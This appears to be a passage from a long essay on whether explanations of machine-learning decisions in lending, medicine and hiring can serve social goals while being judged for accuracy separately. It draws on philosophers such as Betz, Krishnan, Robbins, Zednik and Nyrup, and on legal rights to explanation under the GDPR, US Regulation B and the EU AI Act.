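In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal without relying on probabilities. Betz argued that researchers can always weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. If they can't justify a probability, they can give a range, and if they can't justify a range, they can give an order of magnitude or state what would follow from an assumption without asserting the assumption. Betz's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which has issued guidance of this kind to its authors. The aim is a claim about as certain as "Africa is larger than Australia", so that nobody has to consider the harm of being wrong.

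The earlier example of income and neighbourhood shows how this might work for explanations. For the first applicant, neighbourhood's share under observational SHAP was −5 times the correlation between the two inputs, so a correlation of 0.8 gave −4. An auditor who has only a rough estimate of the correlation could write, "If the correlation is between 0.6 and 1, neighbourhood's share is between −5 and −3." This follows from simple arithmetic, so it remains true even if the correlation turns out to be 0.3. A regulator who doubts the figure of 0.6 can challenge it without challenging the calculation.

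Critics reply that researchers also have to choose how much to hedge. Take the auditor whose 1,000 tests found no decision that depended on neighbourhood. She could say with 95% confidence that it mattered for fewer than 0.3% of applicants, or she could make the weaker claim that it mattered for fewer than 2%. If the weaker claim were false, her chance of finding no case would have been at most 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 600 million, which is low enough to satisfy anyone. But 2% of a million applicants is 20,000 people, and a regulator might find the claim too weak to be useful. She has to balance how much she says against how sure she can be. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a published reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC does not avoid the need to "translate" its claims.

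Betz answers that hedging doesn't go on forever. Once a claim is weak enough, the only doubts left are the kind that would also count against the existence of the external world, and no one considers those when making decisions. Betz also regards value-freedom as an ideal to approach, so an occasional failure does not refute it. *Inductive risk*, a paper on whether the argument from inductive risk refutes value-freedom, similarly defines the ideal as avoiding significant non-epistemic value judgements "as much as possible".

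This answer mostly works in the auditor's case. She can publish the 0.3% and the 2% together, or a curve of such limits, and let each reader decide which one to rely on. She still has to decide when to stop testing, but that decision is about her time and budget and doesn't change what her 1,000 tests support.

The answer is less convincing when an explanation has to be short. A refused applicant gets a letter rather than a curve, and whoever writes "your neighbourhood played no part" has decided for the applicant how much doubt she can ignore. It is therefore easier to separate the two goals in judgement in a technical report than in the explanations most people receive.

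### Other ways to get what people want

The philosopher Maya Krishnan asks what people want an explanation for, and whether they could get it without one. Krishnan doubts that opacity is a problem in its own right. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper of the same name, Pedeferri (2021) reports the complaint that words such as "interpretable" have no clear meaning when applied to algorithms. They may refer to understanding a prediction, the machinery behind it, or the justification for it. Krishnan adds that the cause of a prediction need not justify it. Górski makes the same point about judges and their neurons.

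*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) discusses three aims that Krishnan thinks people can achieve by means other than explanation. One is to be justified in believing what a model predicts. Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. On this theory, a good enough test record can justify a lender in believing a model's predictions. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that people who use machine learning mostly think this way already without saying so, though the paper distinguishes this epistemic justification from moral justification.

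Buijsman objects that a model can be reliable in general but unreliable for a particular person. Suppose a model judges 95% of 10,000 applicants correctly but misjudges half of the 200 who have very short credit histories. It then misjudges only 400 of the other 9,800, or roughly 4%. The 95% accuracy gives an applicant with a short history little reason to trust the model's decision. Buijsman expects Krishnan to reply that software can flag unusual cases without anyone examining how the model works. That is true, but the flag doesn't show which unusual cases the model has handled sensibly. Buijsman leaves open whether explanations actually help people spot the mistakes.

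Another aim is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan thinks investigators can do most of this by examining a model's outcomes and its training data. For instance, a regulator needs only a lender's decisions and the borrowers' records to compare how often the lender refuses equally creditworthy members of two groups. Buijsman largely agrees but warns that such checks may not catch every problem. Krishnan doesn't claim that they will, and describes interpretability as "one tool among many" against discrimination.

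The remaining aim is to know what to do when a model and a person disagree, or how much weight to give their agreement. If a doctor and a model reach the same diagnosis, their agreement is strong evidence when they relied on different signs and weaker evidence when they relied on the same ones. Krishnan says people can find out which signs a model relies on by studying its training data and testing it, without following its steps. Buijsman replies that when the doctor and the model have used the same signs and still disagree, a list of signs won't show which of them is wrong. A doctor who disagreed with a human colleague would ask for the colleague's reasons.

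A further problem with this proposal is that testing a model to find which features it relies on is roughly what feature importance methods do, so Krishnan's substitute for an explanation looks a lot like an explanation. Krishnan could answer that it doesn't involve the model's inner steps. But then the argument is only against demanding one kind of explanation, which much research on explainable AI never offered.

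People can sometimes correct a decision without any explanation of the model, even if "explanation" is defined broadly. Suppose the invented lender's records list an applicant's income as £20,000 when it is £50,000. She can ask to see the record, send in her payslips and have the lender run the model again. Neither she nor the lender's staff need to know how the model turns incomes into scores.

This supports separation in practice, and only in one direction, because it shows that people can sometimes achieve a social goal without understanding the model. They still need accurate information about such things as error rates, refusal rates and the contents of a record. A justified decision is also not necessarily an accountable one, since a lender could have an excellent model that treats every group fairly and still answer to nobody. Krishnan's argument is also more modest than the paper's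 title. Krishnan says it is not decisive and allows that interpretability may be necessary for scientific discovery and for winning the public's trust.

### Explaining decisions instead of models

In the late 2010s Google, Microsoft, the World Economic Forum and many others adopted principles that called for AI to be explicable. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that they should have required explanations for actions that can harm someone, rather than for AI in general. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be silly to demand that children in general be explicable. Similarly, a loan refusal requires an explanation even if a bank manager made the decision by hand, while a move in a board game doesn't require one even if a neural network chose it.

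It follows that people can use opaque models where little is at stake. A bank's fraud detector may lock a customer's card until she confirms a payment, and Robbins thinks only its accuracy matters. A more surprising example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins says it can't do harm, because a patient whose case it misses is no worse off than without the program. This is too optimistic, as Robbins partly concedes in a footnote. Operators who get used to the program may stop listening for the signs themselves and miss some cases they would have caught alone.

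Robbins distinguishes the ethical value of an explanation from its epistemic value. A chess player might learn a lot from an explanation of why a program made a move, but nobody has a duty to provide one. For Robbins, the ethical value lies in giving people control, meaning the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. The explanation should therefore go to whoever uses the model, such as a loan officer, because an applicant usually can't tell whether her debt-to-income ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. But a loan officer's control over the model differs from an applicant's power to hold the lender accountable.

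One of Robbins's examples strengthens Krishnan's point about discrimination. A program that classified moles performed badly on dark skin, although it did not use skin colour to classify them. A perfect explanation of how it classified moles might never have mentioned race, but comparing its error rates on light and dark skin would have exposed the problem.

Robbins keeps the two goals together, however, for the decisions that people argue about most. Robbins holds that a decision about a loan or a prison sentence must be explained by the considerations behind it, and concludes that institutions shouldn't use opaque models to make such decisions. On this view, whoever owes the explanation has to know what produced the decision. Robbins therefore separates the goals mainly for decisions where there was already little demand for accountability.

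### The catch

Robbins also argues that making an opaque model explicable would defeat the purpose of using one. If a lender's model produced reasons for its decisions, a loan officer should overrule a refusal made because the applicant was short and lived in a mostly black neighbourhood, but approve a loan if the reason was that her debts were low compared with her savings. To do this, the officer must already know which reasons are acceptable. In that case, Robbins says, the lender could write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

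An explanation may also cite a factor nobody has considered. Robbins imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a patient's exact eye colour. A doctor couldn't use this to justify the diagnosis, because she wouldn't know whether eye colour was relevant. But she could investigate, and if it proved relevant, doctors and ordinary programs could then use it. Robbins infers that the reason to make opaque models explicable is epistemic rather than moral.

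Buijsman answers that people can often judge reasons without being able to write rules. Most of us can tell whether someone drives well and whether they braked for a sensible reason, but we couldn't write a program that drives. This is why engineers turned to machine learning.

Even when people can list the acceptable reasons, they may not know how to combine them. The invented lender might be sure that income and credit use are both fair considerations without knowing that it should count each £1,000 of income twice as heavily as each percentage point of credit use. Ten acceptable yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in 1,024 ways, and a committee that approved all ten facts would still not know which combinations were good risks. The lender has to learn that from its records, and it can do so with the kind of readable machine-learning model that Rudin recommends. The catch is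 therefore a reason for lenders to avoid opaque models, but not machine learning altogether.

The catch contains a good argument for separation in judgement, although Robbins doesn't use it that way. It assumes that finding out which considerations a model used and deciding whether they are acceptable are separate tasks. The loan officer needs values to decide whether the considerations are acceptable. If she also needed them for the first task, she would have to draw on her disapproval of a consideration to discover that the model had relied on it.

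### Outputs that people can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further and argues that the explanations available for opaque models have some epistemic value but no ethical value. The argument goes through four kinds of output:

| Kind of output | Example | Why an explanation has no ethical value, according to Robbins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable by other means | A mole is cancerous | A biopsy settles the matter |
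| A move in a game | A chess move | Losing a game of chess harms nobody |
| A judgement of what is best | The best candidate for a job | People need the real reasons, which current methods can't supply |
| Generated text or images | A page of software documentation | What matters is whether it serves its purpose and its factual claims are true |

Biopsies correct only some of a program's mistakes. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 moles, 50 of them cancerous, and the program flags 45 of those along with 95 harmless ones. Biopsies will show that the 95 are harmless. But the clinic won't biopsy the five cancers the program missed, so those patients will go home undiagnosed. Lending has the same problem, since a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. People may never check an output that they could check in principle, and an explanation might give them a reason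 to look again.

Robbins puts loans and hiring in the third row, where people can't verify the output and have to examine the reasons. But a model's patterns may not correspond to anything people have words for, and then nobody can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Robbins compares explaining such a model to asking an outside panel to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the panel talk to the committee. Buijsman discusses a related worry raised by Durán and Jongsma. If a tool explains a black box, people need some reason to trust the tool, and may end up wanting another tool to explain that one.

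Buijsman doesn't think this regress is inevitable. For example, people can confirm a counterfactual explanation by making the change and running the model. Robbins's comparison fits image classifiers well, since their inputs are thousands of pixels, but it fits credit models less well because their inputs usually have names like "income". Still, a model may combine several innocent-looking inputs into a proxy for race, which no list of separate inputs would reveal.

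Robbins is also more generous to scientists than to regulators. Robbins says that an explanation that misrepresents a model can still be useful to a cancer researcher, because it may suggest a hypothesis she can test. A regulator could use a doubtful explanation in the same way. If a feature importance score suggests that a lender's model relies on neighbourhood, she can change the neighbourhood in applicants' data and check whether the model's output changes, or compare refusal rates across the city. It is hard to see why an explanation that helps her expose discrimination would have no ethical value, if one that gives a researcher a hypothesis to test has epistemic value.

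### Aspirin, lithium and accuracy

The ethicist Alex John London argues that in medicine, whether a model works should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Buijsman quotes London's observation that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that the reason lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments that made excellent theoretical sense. Evidence from randomised trials protects patients, and London wants hospitals to judge models by the same standard.

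As Buijsman points out, a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can usually explain why she prescribed it. She can say that it helped similar patients, ideally in a trial. A medical board could question her about this account of her conduct and discipline her if it were false. London's examples are therefore good evidence that people can be accountable for using something whose workings nobody understands, but not that they can be accountable without giving reasons.

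Trusting a model without understanding it may also be riskier than trusting a drug that way. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models matters to the extent that it may stop them from working in new settings or make it harder for doctors to work well with them. Aspirin works much the same way from one hospital to another, but a model may depend on how one hospital's staff order tests and fill in records. Using a trial to discover such problems can also be dangerous. A trial of the pneumonia network might well have revealed its mistake about asthma, but it would have put patients at risk, which reading a simpler model did not.

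Sometimes the more accurate model is the less readable one. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends models based on known mechanisms, imagines two models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. Model A uses five measurements that any doctor would understand and catches 75% of cases. Model B combines hundreds of measurements in ways that are hard to interpret and catches 85%, so it would warn of 20 more in every 200 cardiac arrests. The paper's first response is that such gaps often arise because developers have put too little work into the readable alternative. That may be so, but a hospital that has to choose this year can only choose between the models that exist.

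Closer study does resolve some dilemmas of this kind. Grote and Buchholz cite Beigang's argument that two seemingly incompatible standards of fairness can both be satisfied once researchers revise them using methods for inferring causes. The earlier arithmetic about COMPAS still holds for the original standards. But if the revised standards capture what people cared about, part of the apparent moral conflict was a technical problem.

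If the gap between the two models remains, a hospital could reasonably choose Model B and still be accountable for that choice. It could publish the trial results, explain to an inspector why it preferred 85% to 75%, and accept a penalty if it had exaggerated the figures. But it might not be able to tell a particular patient's family why no alarm sounded.

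## The view that purposes are chosen socially and accuracy is judged separately

An intermediate view holds that social goals determine which question an explanation should answer, for whom and in how much detail, while evidence determines whether the answer is correct. For example, an inspector may ask why a hospital chose Model B, while a patient's family asks why no alarm sounded. A good answer to one question may be no use in answering the other. People could disagree about whether the hospital owes the family an answer and still agree about what would make that answer correct.

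### Explanations as answers to questions

Much of this view goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic (the fact someone wants explained), a contrast class (the alternatives the person has in mind), and a relevance relation (which determines what sort of fact would count as a reason).

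The refused applicant's two comparison groups were contrast classes in this sense. Heavy credit use is the main reason she scored lower than applicants in general, and low income is the main reason she scored lower than people who only just passed. Both answers are correct because they answer different questions. Choosing between the two versions of SHAP is more like choosing a relevance relation, since the analyst decides whether to count a fact that only makes a score more likely.

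Van Fraassen held that an answer to a why-question is correct only if the reason it gives is true and is in fact relevant in the chosen sense. People's interests do not decide what is true. The answer "You were using 50% of your credit limit" is false if the person was using 20%, whatever they wanted the answer for.

The weak point of this view is the relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limits on it. If someone may count the positions of the planets as relevant, a true statement about Saturn can explain a death. The obvious remedy is to allow only relations that evidence can confirm or refute, such as how the outcome would have changed if the fact had been different. A lender could then choose which relation to ask about, but not which facts satisfy it.

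### Models that are good enough for something

Similarly, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) proposed judging a scientific model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Sullivan notes that the purpose can be as specific as answering one research question. Parker thinks adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. For example, a map of an underground railway is adequate for working out where to change trains, but not for judging how far apart two stations are. People decide what they want a map for, but someone who doesn't share their purpose could still check whether the map is adequate for it.

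Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan (2014) went further and argued that non-epistemic goals can legitimately outweigh accuracy when people choose a representation for practical use. One of their cases is quick methods for estimating how dangerous chemicals are. Suppose a slow method takes a year per chemical and is right 95% of the time, while a quick one takes a month and is right 85% of the time. In ten years a team could assess 10 chemicals slowly or 120 quickly, and about 102 of the 120 quick assessments would be right. An agency with thousands of untested chemicals could sensibly choose the quick method. But choosing it doesn't make it more accurate, and the agency had to know how accurate both methods were to choose well. So this case supports judging accuracy separately, even when other goals outweigh it.

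In *The Diverse Aims of Science*, the philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that such conflicts are normal, because a tool that suits one scientific aim usually suits others badly. Climate scientists make predictions by comparing several models with incompatible assumptions, so the models can't all represent the causes of climate change accurately. Policymakers may care more about the riskiest outcomes than the most likely ones. Even two attempts at understanding can conflict, since a model that shows how natural selection favours cooperation may obscure the role of learning. If Potochnik is right, we shouldn't expect one explanation of a credit model to suit everyone, because such conflicts arise throughout science.

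### Matching people with questions

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies this approach to machine learning. Zednik adopts a definition on which a system is opaque to a person when she doesn't know what she would need to cite to explain what it does. The same system can therefore be opaque to an applicant and clear to an engineer.

Zednik then borrows four questions from David Marr's work on vision and other cognitive systems: what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the hardware this happens. A bank clerk who types in applications needs to know what goes in and what comes out, including whether to enter the year of birth first. Applicants and regulators mostly ask why, which for Zednik means asking which features of the world the model tracks. Engineers ask how, and sometimes where, because they have to change the system. Asking why can be the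 most revealing, even when a system's outputs are correct. Zednik repeats a probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs.

Here is how the view might apply to the three people who asked about the refused loan:

| Person | What she needs to find out | A possible answer | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
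| Applicant | What would have got her the loan | "An income of £45,000 would have been enough" | The lender reruns the model with £45,000 and it still refuses her |
| Data scientist | Whether the model has learned an accident in the records | "It lowers Tuesday scores only because one branch recorded Tuesday repayments late" | She corrects the records and retrains the model, and it still lowers Tuesday scores |
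| Regulator | Whether the lender treats people born abroad worse | "They score lower only because their credit histories are shorter" | People with equally long histories still score differently depending on where they were born |

Filling in the second column requires knowing what these people are trying to do, but filling in the last column does not. A regulator who hopes for a scandal would have to accept the same result as one who hopes for a quiet year.

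The answers must also be consistent with one another, because the purpose affects only which true things the lender says. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the main reason for her refusal was low income, but tells the regulator that it was heavy credit use. Unless the two answers rest on different comparisons, the lender has told at least one of them something false. A regulator could look for such conflicts without understanding the model.

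Evidence can sometimes settle how-questions even when nobody can read the answer directly from the model. Zednik describes research by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network could solve the inner brackets first, or ignore the brackets and keep a running total, switching plus and minus signs as needed. After the network reads the 3, the first strategy gives −1 and the second gives 6, and telling these apart doesn't require a view about what arithmetic is for. The researchers trained other networks to identify what the original networks represented at each step, and the results fitted the running total better.

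Matching people to questions involves social judgements. Zednik finds it reasonable that European data protection law lets applicants ask why but not how, because their data belong to them while the data structures and processes belong to the company. This reasoning rests on a view about property that an applicant who suspects a mistake in the calculation might reject. The intermediate view allows for such judgements, but people should recognise them as judgements and not as descriptions of what applicants need.

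### Explanations for purposes other than truth

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) object that frameworks like this start from what an audience wants, even though people may disagree about what the audience should be able to do. They call a system explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give the audience the information it needs to draw the inferences relevant to the purpose under discussion.

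Nyrup and Robinson test the definition on a model that a Beijing hospital used to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness within a year. The model was 88% accurate on new patients and was a simple linear function of nine inputs, so it was readable in the ordinary sense. They think it was highly explainable to researchers who wanted to compare it with other findings about the brain. But a doctor deciding whether to adopt it in a hospital with different patients would need to know whether the same correlations held there. Depression, childhood poverty and meditation experience can all affect the brain activity the model relies on, and neuroscientists don't yet know enough to say how much this matters. The model was therefore only partly explainable to her, and studying its formula for longer would not have helped.

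This case is an example of the intermediate view. The verdict depends on the purpose, but a doctor can't make the correlations hold in her hospital, no matter how much she wants the model to work there.

Nyrup and Robinson also consider a harder example, in which a system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that an astrological explanation would be good if its only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story, true or not. But they argue that truth is nearly always also a purpose, and that giving relatives only a coherent story would usually be paternalistic. They still want to leave room for the view that accuracy sometimes matters less, perhaps when someone is dying.

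This concession makes truth one of the purposes people can choose, rather than a separate test that every explanation faces once they have chosen. A company might leave it out. Sullivan points out that if Amazon's notes about why it recommends a product exist only to increase trust or sales, the best note is whichever one does so, whether or not it is faithful. Nyrup and Robinson would not call a merely persuasive note a good explanation, because a good explanation has to improve the customer's ability to draw relevant inferences. But their definition doesn't require those inferences to be true unless truth is part of the purpose.

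It seems simpler to require that all explanations be accurate and say that the astrological story comforts the relatives without explaining anything. Nyrup and Robinson worry that this definition would hide an ethical disagreement. But a doctor and a nurse can argue about whether to tell the family the truth or comfort them, even if they don't call both options explanations.

Official and medical frameworks tend to keep accuracy separate from other requirements. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, the principles of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology require an explanation to be understandable to its recipient and, separately, to describe accurately how the system reached its conclusion. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, checks consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. Separating plausibility from fidelity is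 sensible because plausible but unfaithful explanations may give people misplaced confidence, as Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) warn in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. In a 2026 revision of explanatory pragmatism, summarised in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, an explanation's quality likewise depends on both its faithfulness and people's goals, tools and contexts.

Language models make this separation more important because they can produce a plausible account of almost anything. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "How did the algorithm decide?" from "Why does this make sense?" Meske and colleagues want generative AI to help professionals with the second question. Suppose a system recommends a lower dose of a drug, and a language model explains that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. That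 may be a good medical reason to lower the dose, but if the system ignored the kidney results and relied on the patient's age, the explanation does not describe how it reached the recommendation. Both questions are worth answering, but a nurse needs to know which one the explanation answers. Meske and colleagues also ask how to keep such explanations faithful.

### A true explanation that nobody should accept

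*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes Nora, an invented job applicant who wants to know why an algorithm rejected her. She expects a true answer, not "a just-so story". Kasirzadeh lists six kinds of answer. Three concern the inputs: which ones correlate with the result, which ones caused it, and how Nora compares with similar candidates. The other three concern the system's design, namely its mathematics, its training data and the choice of what to record about people. Kasirzadeh then connects each kind with value judgements and with the people likely to care about it. These people include ethicists, social scientists and other critics, who Kasirzadeh says are missing from Zednik's framework.

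Suppose the true answer is that the algorithm marked Nora down for being a woman. Kasirzadeh says this is not a good explanation, even though it is true and Nora understands it, because the system shouldn't have used her gender. The decision was unacceptable, but that doesn't seem to make the explanation bad. It may be the most useful thing anyone could have told her, especially if she wants to sue. An explanation that made the decision look acceptable would have been worse.

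Kasirzadeh's list is more persuasive as an account of how much an accurate answer can leave out. "Your previous jobs were short" may be what lowered Nora's score. But somebody decided to record the length of her previous jobs and not, say, what she had overcome to get them, and somebody chose whose careers the algorithm would learn from. These decisions are part of why she was rejected, and evidence doesn't determine how far back an explanation should go. The intermediate view can accept this, because choosing the question includes choosing how far back to go.

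### True enough

This view is harder to defend when explanations simplify, as nearly all do. A simplification is partly false, so someone must decide when it is accurate enough to use.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose work Potochnik develops, holds that a claim is true enough when its departure from the truth is negligible for the job it does. Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material into another, is strictly true only of materials that behave the same way in every direction. Potochnik adds that the purpose of the research matters too. A physicist studying other materials may find the law useful for understanding refraction in general, but not for predicting the path of a particular ray. Similarly, biologists sometimes treat a small population as infinite so that they can study natural selection without the effects of chance. Potochnik concludes that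 there is no minimum degree to which every simplification must resemble what it represents, and that science aims at understanding instead of truth.

That conclusion goes further than the examples support. Mapping Ignorance's *Misunderstanding idealization, truth, and understanding (& 2)* (2024) replies that truth can remain an essential aim for scientists even when they use obvious falsehoods and have other goals. The biologist doesn't believe her population is infinite, but her conclusions about natural selection still need to be right. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, also holds that such understanding leads to scientific knowledge.

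Potochnik explains why this tolerance doesn't rescue astrology. Astrologers assert that the planets influence people, whereas biologists only assume an infinite population and know that the assumption is false. The difference matters for explanations of models because a data scientist who fits a straight line to a complicated model knows she has simplified it, but an applicant who reads the result in a letter will take it as fact unless the letter describes it as a simplification.

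Suppose the lender's model adds 2 points for each £1,000 of income up to £40,000, but only 1 point for each £1,000 above that. In its letter, the lender states only "2 points for each £1,000". The applicant, who earns £30,000 and needs 30 more points, works out that she needs to earn £45,000. At that income she would score 80 + 5 − 50 = 35 points and the lender would refuse her again, because she actually needs £50,000. But the rule in the letter is exact for a regulator studying only people who earn less than £40,000. The rule is therefore true enough for the regulator but not for the applicant. Once the purpose is clear, whether the rule serves it is a matter of fact, and nobody has to weigh any harms to settle it.

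Many purposes are less clear-cut. Suppose the lender sends simplified advice to 2,000 refused applicants, and it would work for 1,900 of them. The other 100 might take a second job that doesn't help them get a loan. A more exact letter would spare them, but it might be so complicated that many of the 1,900 would give up on it. Tests can establish these numbers, but not whether the lender may mislead 100 people to help the rest. If the answer depends on how much harm the bad advice would do, as Sullivan's argument about stakes suggests, then social values also affect the judgment of accuracy, which this view leaves to evidence.

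### Who sets the tolerance

One reply, like Jeffrey's, is that the lender can report the error and let each reader decide. The lender could write in the letter that the advice worked for 19 out of 20 people in tests. A woman who would have to leave a sick child in the evenings might then refuse the second job, while someone with time to spare might take it. Reporting the error respects their different circumstances better than any threshold the lender could set.

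But someone has to decide how to measure the error. As with the summary that had the better average but misled the minority, a lender can report how accurate each simplified rule is for each group without ranking the rules. If a reader wants only one rule in her letter, though, someone has to rank them.

The other reply is to accept that accuracy judgements depend on social values to this limited extent. Values decide how much error is tolerable, but they don't affect how much error there is. (Not every tolerance involves a social value, either. A data scientist who accepts a rough summary because she needs it by lunchtime is only being practical. Elliott and Korf, in *Values in Science*, complain that much of the debate runs together different concepts of values.)

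This reply works best if people state the tolerance as part of the question. For example, a regulator might ask whether the lender's advice works for at least 95% of the people who receive it and at least 90% of those in every ethnic group. The advice works for 1,900 of 2,000 people, which just meets the first condition. If 60 of the 100 failures are in a group of 200 people, the advice works for only 70% of that group and fails the second condition. Anyone can check whether the advice meets these conditions, including people who think 90% is too strict.

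A critic could call this cheating, because any value found at the second stage could apparently be moved back to the first. The objection has some merit, but the move succeeds only if people can state the tolerance in advance and then reach the same verdict whatever their politics. If the result of a test depended on who wanted the lender to pass, rewording the question would not help.

A more practical difficulty is that people often don't know what they will tolerate until they see the results. The regulator may never have thought of setting a condition for each group until she saw the 70% figure. She could reasonably add one then and test again. But a lender could keep changing the conditions until its advice passed, so somebody should record the changes. The two stages are still distinct, but people may have to go through them more than once.

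### What happens to Harding's remark

On its mildest reading, Harding's remark about the explanations science favours fits this view easily, because it is about which questions get answered, not whether the answers are accurate.

The view is less helpful in explaining why science favours some questions over others. Nyrup and Robinson call their framework neutral about which purposes matter and ask only that people state them openly. This would at least expose a purpose that everyone in a field shares but nobody mentions, the kind of assumption Harding most wanted researchers to examine. Kasirzadeh goes a little further by bringing more people into the discussion. But a lender could state its purposes openly and accurately answer every question it had set itself without ever addressing the applicant's questions.

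## Whether holding someone to account requires knowing how the model works

A lender that chooses which questions to answer can answer them all truthfully without telling a refused applicant anything she wanted to know. Laws on explanation try to prevent this by specifying some of the questions in advance. These laws are also relevant to whether the epistemic and social goals can be separated in practice. Krishnan and Robbins think people can often get what they want from a decision without an explanation of the model. Others think nobody can properly answer for a decision without some account of how the model reached it.

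In Bovens's sense of accountability, one party explains and another judges. So the requirement to know how the model works might apply to the lender that explains, the applicant who asks, or the court or regulator that judges. They may need to know about the decision (which facts counted against this applicant), the model (how it turns facts into scores in general) or the organisation (why it uses this model and set the pass mark at 40).

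### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough.

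Suppose a score is the average of one mark for age and one for address. A customer with 90 for age and 10 for address scores 50, as does a customer with 10 for age and 90 for address, and "equal weighting" accurately describes the formula for both. But address hurt the first customer and age hurt the second, and neither could learn this from the description. CK's position was even stranger, because the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

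A court in Vienna then had to decide what the company must hand over. The court's expert wanted CK to have her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

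The Viennese court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the calculation, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. The Viennese court could decide that it was enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the company really had produced two conflicting assessments, it would also have to explain the difference.

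The judges' reasons were mainly social. They said the right exists chiefly so that people can give their view of an automated decision and contest it. Here a social goal clearly determines what an explanation contains. But the word "actually" adds a condition that an explanation can't meet just by serving a social goal, since an explanation of a procedure the company didn't use would fail however helpful CK found it.

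The formula still matters under the ruling. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when a trade secret was at risk, but the judges held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. Under this procedure, CK may learn about the decision in her case while a judge examines the model. The Viennese court had worried that companies could otherwise give false explanations, and CK would have little chance of detecting one on her own.

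### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary on the regulation doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough as a stated reason, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

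The commentary also says that a lender using a scoring system must give as reasons only factors that the system actually scored. The lender must include a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. An applicant may therefore learn that she was denied a loan because her car is old without learning why a car's age should matter. Selbst and Barocas call this kind of rule nonintuitive.

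The lender needs to know more than it tells the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, stated that having a complicated model doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't choose the nearest item from the agency's sample form if that item wasn't the real reason. The agency can withdraw these statements, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

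The EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in the decision-making procedure. That explanation could include whether a loan officer looked at the score, and whether she had the authority to overrule it. An applicant could learn this without knowing anything about the model's weights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will probably matter most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help.

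The right in Article 86 appears to have been in force since August 2026, but a refused applicant may find it difficult to use until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Days earlier, the European Union had published amendments that postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, and those for systems used in areas such as credit and employment now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places it in a separate chapter, under remedies. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. The Act will also mostly not apply to systems already in use before the new date unless their designs change significantly.

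| Rule | What the affected person should receive | What she mainly learns about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, as interpreted in CK's case | The procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data | The decision, with some of the model's general logic |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | The decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision and the system's role in it | The decision and part of the organisation's procedure |

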